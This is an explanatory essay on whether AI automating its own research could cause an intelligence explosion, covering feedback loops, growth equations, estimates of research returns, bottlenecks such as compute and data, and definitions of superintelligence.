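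Since the cars began to work, their spread has partly supported the critics. Waymo didn't need new roads, and it didn't have to persuade taxi firms to buy its technology, because it competed with them directly. Its cars were still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets after the freeway pause. Even so, the 270 million miles in its safety analysis are less than a hundredth of one percent of what Americans drive in a year. Waymo has to buy a car for every few dozen daily rides and get permission in each new place, whereas a firm that sells AI bookkeeping has to do neither.

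AI should therefore spread more slowly through driving than through most other work, because driving is physical, dangerous and closely regulated, and failures happen in public. Software is near the fast end, and 31% of the large companies in McKinsey's survey already use coding agents well beyond the trial stage. A human-level AI could plausibly take over much of the world's computer-based work within several years of becoming cheap and reliable, but take decades to spread through hospitals, courts and roads. A laboratory can have AI do its research without permission from any of these slower sectors.

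## How a population of AIs could become more intelligent

A laboratory that can run a million human-level AIs has an enormous workforce, but it doesn't yet have superintelligence. It can increase the amount of research they do by running them faster, running more of them or making each one think better. These methods help with different problems.

### What speed, numbers and better thinking can solve

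Suppose the laboratory wants its models to learn from a tenth of the examples they need now. To test an idea, an AI working at human speed spends a week thinking and programming, and the experiment then runs for another week. The table gives the longest time to a solution in three versions of the problem.

| Who works on it | One of 200 known ideas works | The answer takes ten discoveries, each building on the last | The answer is beyond any current AI |
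|---|---|---|---|
| One AI at human speed | 400 weeks | 20 weeks | Never |
| 200 AIs at human speed | 2 weeks | 20 weeks | Never |
| One AI at ten times human speed | 220 weeks | 11 weeks | Never |
| One AI that can rule out 95% of bad ideas in advance | 20 weeks | 20 weeks, or less if it can skip steps | Possibly soon |

Extra copies are ideal when the work can be split into independent parts, provided that the laboratory has enough chips to run 200 experiments at once. They don't help with the chain of discoveries, because each step must be finished before the next can start. Faster researchers help in both cases, but they can't even halve the time, because each experiment still takes a week.

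The value of faster thinking therefore depends on the field. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky contrasts astronomy with mathematics. Astronomers who thought twice as fast would gain little, because they would still have to wait for telescopes, whereas a mathematician needs little except thought. Yudkowsky believes that most fields are limited by thought, because most laboratories close at night, which would make no sense if their work were limited by instruments. By that test, AI research is closer to astronomy, because its chips run day and night and companies can't get enough of them.

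Yudkowsky illustrates the limits of adding more minds with a 1999 chess game, in which Garry Kasparov played over the internet against a team that chose its moves by vote. More than 50,000 people took part, about 5,000 voted on a typical move, and several strong young players coordinated them. The team played far better than any of its members could have alone, but Kasparov won after 62 moves. The game is weak evidence about AI because most of the voters were amateurs and, as Yudkowsky concedes, Kasparov was reading the team's online discussions. A team of 5,000 Kasparovs would have been much stronger, although they might all have overlooked the same move.

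Better thinking matters most for problems that no amount of work at the present level of intelligence would solve. Yudkowsky points out that some people probably can't understand linear algebra. Given endless time and paper, such a person could simulate a great mathematician's brain by hand and still not understand the subject. Nobody knows how many important problems are beyond human-level minds in this way. If none are, faster AIs and more of them would eventually be enough, and better thinking would only save time.

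A large population of human-level AIs can also do AI research and design a successor more intelligent than any of them. The successor then joins the research, creating a feedback loop.

### Three feedback loops

Forethought describes three such loops. The table includes Forethought's very rough estimates of how far each loop could raise effective compute before reaching physical limits.

| Loop | What AI does | Main delay | Where AI has to work | Room for growth |
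|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Finds better training methods, data and other software | About three months to train a new model | One AI company | A trillionfold |
| Chip design | Improves chips and the technology for making them | Many months to adapt factories and make the new chips | Chip firms such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML | A millionfold |
| Chip production | Builds and runs chip factories, with robots | Years to build a factory | Mines, transport, construction and factories | 100,000-fold, using energy captured on Earth |

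The delays matter as much as the size of the improvements. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Growth was that slow only because 0.6% of the neutrons came out late. Without the delay, the same multiplication factor would have doubled their number every tenth of a second.

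For AI, the corresponding delay is the generation time, or how long one cycle of the feedback loop takes. A three-month software loop can run 12 times in three years, which is about how long it may take to build a chip factory. If each cycle made AI 1.5 times better, 12 cycles would make it about 130 times better. Some software improvements are even faster, because a company can train an existing model further in days or weeks.

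The software loop also depends least on the rest of the world. A company can automate its own researchers without robots, so its research can speed up even if AI hasn't spread worldwide. Customers may still have to pay for the chips, but they don't have to hand their own work over to AI.

The chip-design loop needs AI to spread to a few more companies. Forethought expects this to happen later, partly because much of the expertise passes from master to apprentice and isn't written down for an AI company to train on. AI would also have to test many of its ideas in physical experiments. The main companies are in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, so power over this kind of explosion would be more widely shared than if one company could do it all with software.

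Only the chip-production loop needs AI and robots throughout industry. It fits the three-stage picture best, although even here AI could take over the mines and factories while people still ran the schools and courts. In one scenario that Forethought finds fairly plausible, neither software nor chip design is enough to make progress accelerate. With all three loops running, AI progress starts no faster than it was in 2020–2024, but eventually becomes extremely fast because there is so much room for growth. In this scenario, amplification would have to wait until AI and robots had saturated industry.

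### What happened when people filled the world

Humans are the nearest precedent for the three-stage picture. People reached Tasmania about 34,000 years ago, according to Henrich (2004), and they reached most of the world's habitable land long before anyone built a steam engine. Their brains were much like ours. So a population of roughly equal minds spread around the world first, and its technology advanced rapidly only later.

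The economist Michael Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, explains the acceleration by the number of people:

1. Output depends on technology, people and land. Since the amount of land is fixed, Y = A × p^α, where Y is output, A is technology, p is population and α is less than 1. Doubling the population less than doubles output.
2. When people have more than they need to live on, the population grows until income per person falls back to that level. Better technology therefore leads to more people rather than richer ones.
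3. Each person has the same chance of inventing something, and everyone can use the invention. Technology therefore grows at a rate of g × p, where g is how inventive each person is.
4. Putting these together, the population grows at a rate of g × p ÷ (1 − α).

A world with twice as many people therefore grows twice as fast. If 1 − α, which is land's share of output, is one-third, then a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people. Those people produce the next improvement sooner, so growth is faster than exponential. Kremer compares this prediction with estimates of world population:

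| Year | Population | Growth per year | Time to double at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BC | 125,000 | 0.0003% | 233,000 years |
| 10,000 BC | 4 million | 0.0045% | 15,000 years |
| AD 1 | 170 million | 0.056% | 1,200 years |
| 1650 | 545 million | 0.23% | 310 years |
| 1900 | 1.6 billion | 0.83% | 83 years |
| 1960 | 3 billion | 2.0% | 34 years |
| 1980 | 4.5 billion | 1.8% | 38 years |

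Between the date in the first row and 1960, population rose about 24,000-fold and its growth rate about 6,800-fold. The early figures are little better than guesses, but the growth rate clearly rose a great deal, as the model predicts. Under ordinary exponential growth, it would have stayed constant.

Kremer, quoted in Athenarium's *The population-technology dynamic*, also compares regions that lost contact with one another when the last Ice Age ended, around 12,000 years ago. By 1500, the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, which had farming, cities and elaborate calendars. The people of mainland Australia were hunters and gatherers, and Tasmanians lacked even the mainland's boomerangs and bone needles. The regions rank in the same order by land area, and so roughly by how many people they could support.

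Four regions are a small sample, though, and they differed in more than size. The Old World also had most of the large animals that people could domesticate, such as horses and cattle.

Population size is another explanation for the Tasmanian case. Tasmania was isolated for 10,000 years, the longest isolation known in human history, according to Discover's *Ten Thousand Years of Solitude*. The first settlers were skilled toolmakers, but their descendants used much simpler tools. Henrich concluded that the population, about 4,000 in the eighteenth century, had at some point become too small to pass complex skills from one generation to the next, according to Per Square Mile's *100,000 Years of Dramatic Population Changes* (2012). *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* found that islands with few people had simpler tools around the time Europeans arrived. Two earlier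 studies of continental populations found no link between population size and technology, but they lacked data on how much contact the groups had with one another.

If Henrich is right, Tasmania is better evidence that small populations lose skills than that they invent fewer. Copying a file loses nothing, so even a small population of AIs would keep every skill it had, and growing wouldn't help it retain more.

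Kremer's simple model also doesn't fit recent decades. Population growth has slowed since the 1960s even though there are more people than ever. Kremer explains this by assuming that people have fewer children as they get richer, but that gives companies no reason to run fewer AIs. The economist Charles Jones raises an objection that applies more directly to AI. Productivity growth didn't rise with population after the Second World War, which suggests that new ideas were getting harder to find. Kremer replies that the model still fits the long history. Even if each invention added only a fixed amount to technology, population growth would rise with roughly the two-thirds power of population, so a population eight times as large would grow four times as fast.

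Another difficulty is that some of the most populous countries, such as China and India, had low research output for much of the twentieth century. Kremer suggests that people may invent more when they have more income, and AIs may likewise invent more when they have more resources. A billion AIs processing insurance claims might contribute very little to technology, because their employers won't give them chips for experiments. Near-identical AIs may also keep having the same ideas, whereas Kremer's model assumes that each new person is another independent chance of an invention. The human precedent therefore makes it plausible that larger populations speed up technology, but adding AI workers would probably help less than adding the same number of human inventors.

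### Better brains instead of more of them

Yudkowsky draws a different lesson from the human past, by comparing people with other apes:

1. Human brains are about four times as large as chimpanzees' brains. If size were all that mattered, evolution could have closed the gap quickly, because organs can change size fast when there is strong pressure to do so. Most of the difference must therefore be in how the brain works.
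2. Our ancestors' intelligence seems to have improved at a steady or rising pace. Skulls, tools and campfires give no sign that each improvement took ten times as long as the last.
3. Evolution managed this through random mutations, with no foresight, and it didn't become much better at designing brains along the way.
4. An AI researcher has foresight, and each improvement to its own design makes it better at finding the next.
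5. Self-improvement should therefore speed up once an AI is good enough to make significant changes to itself.

The brain's energy use supports the second step. The brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, so a more efficient brain could have shrunk and saved food. Human brains grew instead, which suggests that extra thinking was still worth the energy it required.

Yudkowsky also sets out the main objection. People may have landed on the Moon, while chimpanzees did not, largely because people are more numerous and can use language to build on one another's discoveries. A species can acquire language only once, so if language accounts for most of the gap, a better brain might not bring a comparable gain again. He replies that people may have barely started to share knowledge, since they can't copy a skill directly from one mind to another, as AIs could. But he admits that even a little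 sharing might bring most of the benefit, and that growth records can't easily settle the question.

The argument is a good reason to doubt that intelligence gets drastically harder to improve below the human level. It is much weaker evidence about what happens above that level, because the fossil record contains nothing more intelligent than people. It also depends on a single line of descent, and skulls and stone tools are only a rough guide to intelligence.

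Kremer and Yudkowsky can both be right, because they explain different things. Kremer compares human societies, whose members have much the same brains, so numbers would naturally matter. But a billion chimpanzees still wouldn't have invented the steam engine. Yudkowsky points out that people could never use their discoveries to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. Farming and science made humanity more numerous and more capable, but babies were still born with the same kind of brain. AIs that do AI research don't have this limitation, and they don't need a population of billions to begin.

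### How much AI research AI now does

The software loop has already started, though people are still part of it. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development done by AI with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. AI wrote over 80% of the company's approved code by May 2026, up from a few percent in January 2025. This didn't depend on AI spreading through the economy, since very few ordinary businesses had handed over even one task to AI by the previous winter.

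Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the 26% figure as part of an effort to show the public the progress inside AI companies. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company took about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and grouped them by type. Its AI, Claude, investigated how staff did each type of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated it was. AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work but did none of it fully autonomously. Claude isn't an ideal judge of how its own maker uses it, but the jump from 1% to 26% is probably too large to come mainly from rating errors.

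The share of work that AI does is a poor guide to the speed of progress. If the 26% took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. AI also speeds up some of the work it shares with people, but even when coding is very fast, other work can limit progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work into engineering, such as writing code and overseeing training, and research decisions. METR's Thomas Kwa argues that faster coding can raise output only so far if the work other than coding is a strict bottleneck.

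People who study the question closely disagree about how much faster staff would have to work to double the pace of progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling it would take about ten times the productivity gain the company had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes this to mean staff working about 40 times as fast, and argues that working five times as fast would be enough. The same productivity figures can therefore support very different conclusions about how close an intelligence explosion is.

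Measuring progress directly avoids this problem. METR estimates, partly from the scores of Anthropic's models on a general index of AI capability, that the company is progressing about twice as fast as it used to. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that these scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half. The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. Anthropic had told the public in August that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research, but *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that one indicator in the company's private report implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR cautions that much of the evidence it couldn't publish had several plausible interpretations.

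Progress can also speed up for other reasons. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best models' scores started improving almost twice as fast from April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. AI did little of the research then. That speedup can't explain METR's result, because METR's comparison period began in March 2024, but a similar change in methods could explain part of that result.

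AI can also contribute a lot to progress without speeding it up. Chan and colleagues report that Google says it uses AI to some degree in almost all of its coding, technical design and work on research ideas, but widespread use doesn't show how fast a company is progressing. Suppose each year's improvements take 30% more work to find than the last year's, and AI raises researchers' productivity by 30% a year. Progress then continues at the same pace, whereas without AI it would slow by almost a quarter each year.

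## When the feedback loop speeds up and when it fades

An intelligence explosion requires AI to raise researchers' productivity faster than improvements get harder to find. The feedback loop could do this because each improvement in AI also enlarges the research workforce.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives a simple example. A company's hardware has room for one copy of an AI, which writes one research paper a month. After two papers, the AI is twice as efficient, so two copies fit on the same hardware. What happens next depends on how many papers it takes to double efficiency again:

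- If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the company needs 2 papers, then 6, then 18. The number of copies only doubles each time, so these doublings take 2 months, 3 months and 4.5 months. Progress is fading.
- If each doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the company needs 2, then 3, then 4.5. The doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months and just over one month. If this pattern continued, efficiency would become infinite after eight months.

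Ideas get harder to find whether the feedback loop speeds up or fades, so diminishing returns stop the loop only if the difficulty grows faster than the workforce. The philosopher David Thorstad uses diminishing returns to argue against an intelligence explosion.

### The growth equation

Charles Jones published an equation in 1995 that describes this contest for technology in general. Ord applies it to AI:

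improvement per year = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

A is the AI's computational efficiency, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is. The outcome depends on the two exponents:

- λ (lambda) reflects duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If λ is 0.6, they make only about 1.5 times as much, because some of them repeat one another's work.
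- β (beta) reflects how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a fixed group of researchers takes equally long over every doubling of efficiency. If β is 0.4, each doubling takes the group about 1.3 times as long as the last.

With human researchers, progress slows down unless companies keep hiring. Once AI does all the research, the amount of labour is compute times efficiency, or L = C × A. Putting C × A in place of L gives:

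improvement per year = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

Dividing by A turns this into a growth rate:

growth rate = δ × C^λ × A^(λ − β)

If the company has a fixed number of chips, only A can change. When λ is greater than β, the growth rate rises as the AI improves, so the loop speeds up. When λ is smaller than β, the growth rate falls and the loop fades. When they are equal, the growth rate stays constant, so efficiency grows exponentially.

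Papers often combine the two exponents into one number, r, the returns to research effort, but they define it differently. Chan and colleagues define r as λ ÷ β, while Ord defines it as 1 + λ − β. Both equal 1 when λ equals β, so they give the same answer about whether the loop speeds up. But if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, r is 1.5 by the first definition and 1.2 by the second, so anyone comparing estimates has to check which one a paper uses. All values of r below are λ ÷ β.

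### Two worked cases

Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes six months, Forethought's estimate of the pace of AI software progress in early 2025. In this model, each later doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before.

With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, a company would need 1.6 times as many researchers after each doubling to keep doubling at the same pace. It gets twice as many, so each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last. If the first takes 6 months, the second takes 5.2 months and the third 4.5 months. Infinitely many doublings would fit into 6 ÷ (1 − 0.87), or about 46 months.

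If the two values were swapped, the company would need 2.8 times as many researchers after each doubling but would still get only twice as many. Each doubling would then take 1.15 times as long as the last.

The table shows how many times more efficient the AI becomes.

| Time | λ = 0.6, β = 0.4 | λ = β | λ = 0.4, β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 4.5 | 4 | 3.7 |
| 24 months | 38 | 16 | 10 |
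| 36 months | 1,800 | 64 | 24 |
| 45 months | 48 million | 180 | 42 |

After a year, the three cases are almost impossible to tell apart because nobody can measure AI efficiency that precisely. A company could be well into its second year of automated research before it knew which case it was in. Ord similarly argues that tiny differences decide the outcome near the borderline, and that measurements of AI are rough and noisy.

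The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, but the speed depends on the difference between λ and β. If λ were 1.2 and β were 0.8, r would still be 1.5, but the model would reach infinity in about 25 months instead of 46.

A fading loop can also be fast for a while. Automation would give a company far more researchers, and Forethought guesses that this alone could cut the doubling time from six months to one or two months. If the first doubling took a month and r were 0.7, software would still become about 30 times better in a little under a year, before progress became much slower. The initial jump in speed could therefore be dangerous even if no acceleration followed.

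Ord isn't sure that anybody in the field expects a real AI to reach infinity. The model would stop fitting before 46 months, but it could fit well until efficiency had risen a thousandfold or a millionfold.

### Estimates of r

Before AI does all the research, researchers can estimate r by comparing how fast technology has improved with how fast research effort has grown. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that when both grow steadily, r is the first rate divided by the second. If research effort doubles every year and efficiency doubles every eight months, r is 1.5.

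The most cited estimates come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. According to Chan and colleagues, Ho and Whitfill studied three subfields of AI and measured research labour by the number of people publishing papers in each. Their central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9, which would mean that the loop speeds up. But the 90% intervals are wide (0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2), and only the last excludes a loop that fades.

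Earlier work by Epoch AI, which Forethought summarises, found similar results. The central estimates were 1.4 for image recognition (with a range of 0.8 to 2.4), 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method of optimisation) and 3.5 for programs that solve certain logic problems. The estimate for computer chess was 0.8, so a loop confined to improving chess programs would have faded.

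Chan and colleagues work out what Ho and Whitfill's numbers would mean for a fully automated laboratory:

1. The averages for the three subfields are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01.
2. Each doubling of efficiency therefore takes about 76% as long as the last.
3. The first takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements take to double training efficiency.
4. After eight or nine doublings, progress is ten times as fast as at the start. This takes about 17 months.
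5. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

The calculation assumes that r stays the same and that nothing else slows progress. It also uses a strange value for λ, 1.40, which means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. In Jones's model, λ is at most 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work. But the forecast depends far less on λ than on r. If λ were 1 and r stayed the same, progress would take about 23 months to become ten times as fast, whereas if r were below 1, progress would never accelerate.

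The estimates of r may be too high, because past improvements in software happened while compute was growing rapidly, and some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from the extra compute. Other problems could make the estimates too low. Most leave out improvements made after a model's main training. They also treat a more capable AI as equivalent to a larger number of researchers, though it may be that no number of mediocre researchers can replace a brilliant one. Counting authors could cause errors in either direction, since important ideas may come from people in neighbouring fields.

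The effect of growing compute is probably the most serious of these problems. An automated laboratory's workforce could grow a hundredfold while its hardware barely grew, and nothing like that has happened in AI research before.

### Whether the loop is strong enough now

All these estimates describe what would happen after full automation. Cunningham and colleagues, most of them economists, ask whether the loop that exists today could keep accelerating AI progress without any more people or hardware. They multiply three numbers, and the product has to be above 1:

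loop strength = returns to research × research gained from better AI × better AI gained from better software

The first number is set to 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The third is about 6.5, which is how many points the Epoch Capabilities Index rises each time effective compute grows 2.7-fold. The index combines many tests of AI into one score. The second number must therefore be above 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to make research at least about 15% more productive.

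Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the company's leading model of early 2025. Anthropic's engineers said that AI had made them four times as productive over roughly the same period. That is a compounded productivity gain of 9% per point, or about 60% of the strength the loop needs. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but that the gain per point is rising.

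*Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) uses the same model but is much more sceptical. Naam estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. With Cunningham and colleagues' other numbers, this would mean a gain of only 1.5–3% per point, or research that was 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive after 16 points. That range is plausible, since technical workers in a METR survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite thought AI had made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Much of the disagreement could therefore be about how much AI helps researchers, which nobody has measured well.

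Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, summarises Naam's supporting arguments, which are that AI can automate only short pieces of research, that each improvement in AI should speed up research by less than the one before, and that continued progress takes exponentially more compute and money. Naam also saw no sign in September that progress was accelerating. This last argument now looks weak, since METR found in November that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI.

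But one doubling doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself. Zinner (2026) writes in *Better Models, Better Tools, or a Positive Feedback Loop?* that Anthropic's technical reports had suggested that a single exceptional model, Claude Mythos Preview, caused a one-time jump. Smith also describes an analysis by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of it costs more than the last. If the acceleration depends on ever-larger budgets, it will stop when spending levels off.

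Two of Cunningham's group also work at METR, which published their short note on the paper in July 2026. They call the paper's numerical estimates "very loose" and a first draft. The note lists several ways an acceleration could fade, including shortages of data or compute and AI that is good only at certain kinds of research. They don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and they "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration", which is weaker than forecasting one. Given how uncertain the middle number is, this seems a fairer reading of the evidence than either confidently forecasting such an acceleration or denying it, as Naam does.

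### How short a generation can get

The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, as if an AI became slightly better every second and used each gain immediately. In practice, a company trains a model, uses it to design a better one and then has to train that one too. Ord shows that these steps strongly affect whether growth could reach infinity.

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published an example of this speedup in 1985. In his example, computers at first double in speed every two years, and AIs running on those computers take over the work of making them faster. After the first doubling, the AIs think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on. The total time is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … years, which adds up to four, so infinitely many doublings would happen within four years.

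Ord separates how much each trip round the loop improves the AI from how long the trip takes, which is the generation time. He proves that growth reaches infinity at a fixed date only if both of these conditions hold:

1. Generation times shrink towards zero so fast that infinitely many of them add up to a finite time.
2. The AI's ability eventually passes every level, however high.

The first condition is the difficult one. Generation times of 1 year, ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on satisfy it, because they add up to two years. Generation times of 1 year, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on also shrink towards zero, but they fail it because their sum grows without limit. Larger improvements can't make up for generations that shorten too slowly. If every generation takes three months, only 20 of them fit into five years, and 20 finite improvements can't add up to an infinite one. If generations shorten fast enough, even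 the same small improvement each time adds up to an infinite one in a finite time.

In the first worked case, λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4. If a better AI can join the research only once every three months, efficiency rises about 275-fold in 36 months instead of 1,800-fold, and about 5,100-fold in 45 months instead of 48 million-fold. It no longer becomes infinite at 46 months, but it has still risen about 500 million-fold by 60 months, so the delay postpones the enormous increases by only about a year.

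Ord's theorem is therefore a strong argument against a literal singularity but a weak one against an intelligence explosion. Ord stresses that AI progress could become dangerously fast without a singularity. If automation made progress ten times as fast and progress then stayed at that speed, each year would bring as much progress as a decade did before.

Ord expects generation times to eventually reach a minimum. An AI can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but this changes only a small part of the system, and the gains would soon run out. Improving a model's main training takes months, and replacing the machines that print advanced chips could take decades. He finds it plausible that growth in an explosion would accelerate while automation shortened the generations, continue at a fast but steady rate once they could get no shorter, and level off as the AI approached some limit.

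For a software loop, the main delay is the three months or so of training, and Chan and colleagues suggest two ways around it. A company can keep improving an existing model with further training, and it can use more efficient methods to reach the same ability in less time. If a new method halves the compute that training takes, the company can finish in half the time or train a more capable model in the same time, but not both. Nobody knows how far either approach could go. Ord suggests that companies might have to report their generation times, which would at least show whether those times were falling.

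### Compute for experiments

AI researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside its final training runs. If the number of researchers rose a hundredfold without a similar increase in chips, most researchers might spend their time waiting to run experiments.

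The growth equation leaves out experimental compute. Suppose that progress requires both labour and compute, and that they matter equally. A hundredfold rise in labour alone then raises research effort only tenfold. In the first worked case, this halves λ from 0.6 to 0.3, which is less than the β of 0.4. Each doubling now takes 1.07 times as long as the last, so the loop fades instead of exploding.

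Nobody knows how well extra thinking can make up for missing experiments. Chan and colleagues say the limited data suggest that a software explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Experiments might have to grow this way because small ones may not show what works in large models. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings much larger gains when developers train with a lot of compute than when they train with little.

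If many discoveries are like this, better algorithms may be of little use without more chips to train on. Cunningham and colleagues model the extreme case, in which algorithms stop helping once they outgrow the available training compute.

The main reply is that experiments need less compute as AI becomes more efficient. If each needs half as much, a laboratory can run twice as many on the same chips. But this doesn't help if each new generation of AI requires experiments twice as large. A better reply is that researchers already predict how large models will perform from much smaller ones, and millions of AI researchers might get better at this. They could also choose their experiments more carefully or find improvements that need no experiments at all.

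A laboratory could test some of this now. Cunningham and colleagues propose randomly assigning teams different amounts of labour and compute and comparing their results. A cheaper option is to ask a company's managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both. Their guesses would be poor evidence, but better than nothing.

### Data

AI progress depends on data as well as chips. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that the supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress beyond 2028. People may also find it hard to write useful training examples for an AI that is more capable than they are. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* argues that a shortage of data could delay the intelligence explosion, and that the delay might be good.

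Reinforcement learning partly solves the problem wherever a computer can check the answers, because the AI can then generate as much practice as the hardware allows. Computers can check answers in much of AI research, as well as in mathematics and programming.

This means that a shortage of data slows the feedback loop less than it limits the abilities the loop produces. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help AI to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. The narrow abilities could accelerate while the broad ones lagged behind. An AI could make training a thousand times cheaper without becoming much better at negotiating a company merger, because it can't practise on thousands of real mergers and few negotiators write down everything they know.

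Ord adds that even unlimited effective compute might not help in fields where nobody has a clear way to score the answers. Some measures of ability could also become infinite without anything extraordinary happening. For example, an AI's average time between mistakes on a set of tasks becomes infinite when it reaches 100% reliability on them.

But progress in narrow abilities could lead to broader progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an AI working only to raise its test scores might discover how to learn a new skill from very few examples, as people do. It could then learn from far less data in every field.

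### Tasks that AI can't do

Progress can stall when AI is good at improving only some of the software, just as the work left to people limits the pace of research. Suppose training a model takes two steps that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that step ten times more efficient cuts the total cost by 45%, and making it free would cut it by only 50%. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls. Some software also has little room for improvement. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

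A spurt like this would look just like the beginning of an intelligence explosion. Companies would report impressive savings from automated research, and it would become clear only later that AI had solved the easy half of the problem. This is a reason to be cautious about extrapolating from a single year of rapid progress.

Dwarkesh Patel, whom Smith quotes, doubts that any part of AI research will stay too difficult for AI for long. In 2023, AI couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 it solved one of mathematics' famous Millennium Prize problems in 88 hours. Patel argues that AI research, like mathematics, rewards persistence and combining ideas from different fields, and allows AI to check its results and practise thousands of times.

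This is a good argument about how capable AI researchers could become. It is less convincing about how fast they could work, because a computer can check a proof quickly, but testing an idea on a large model may take weeks and thousands of chips.

Research judgement may be easier to automate than many people expect. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic compared its models with human researchers at deciding what to do next in a project. Its 2025 models did better half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, did better 64% of the time. But judgement also includes deciding which problem to work on for the next two years, which is much harder to test.

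Chan and colleagues also cite theoretical work by Davidson and others in which an explosion happens despite such bottlenecks if AI takes over the remaining tasks quickly enough in both software and hardware research. But this work can't be used to predict which tasks will be hard to automate or how long they will stay that way, and there are hardly any data on either.

### Help from the rest of the economy

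Economic feedback loops could make AI progress accelerate even if the software loop is too weak to sustain itself. Better AI earns more money, which buys more chips for training and experiments, and its users supply more data. Cunningham and colleagues show that these economic loops add to the strength of the software loop. If the software loop had a strength of 0.6 and the economic loops contributed another 0.5, the total would be 1.1 and progress would accelerate.

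This is the growth models' best support for the three-stage picture, because AI's spread through the economy would help to start the explosion. The explosion would also be slower, because the economic loops depend on customers, factories, power stations and politics. Local opposition, for example, led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. A laboratory can avoid these delays for a while if its software loop is strong enough on its own, but if it needs more chips, it has to wait for them to be built.

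## What superintelligence is and what could prevent it

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity and social skills. A network of computers could qualify. Companies and the scientific community can do things that no single person can, but they aren't intellects (nobody can hold a conversation with the scientific community, for example), so they don't qualify.

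Genewein and colleagues compare AI with organisations instead. By their definition, a superintelligence must outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem, and finish in perhaps a tenth of the time. The experts may use only the technology of 2010, because otherwise they could build a superintelligence and use it to solve the problem. The system must also outperform them at virtually every kind of task, which rules out programs that excel only at chess or at predicting protein shapes.

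In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguishes three forms, which *Superintelligence 5*, a guide for an online reading group, summarises:

- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform anything that exists today.
- A quality superintelligence does intellectual work that people can't do in practice, much as people do things that chimpanzees can't.

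Each form is best at different tasks, but any of them could eventually build the others. A fast mind could spend a thousand years of its own time designing a better one, and a large group could divide the same research among its members. Bostrom says the forms differ in "direct reach" but have the same "indirect reach". He has also suggested that better designs and learning methods may matter more than speed or memory, although their effects are harder to predict.

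### Superintelligence or a larger civilisation

Suppose 300 million copies of a human-level AI are working around the world. Fifty thousand experts working for ten years do 500,000 years of work. If each copy matched an expert, together they could do that much in less than a day. The amount of labour is therefore no obstacle to superintelligence as DeepMind defines it.

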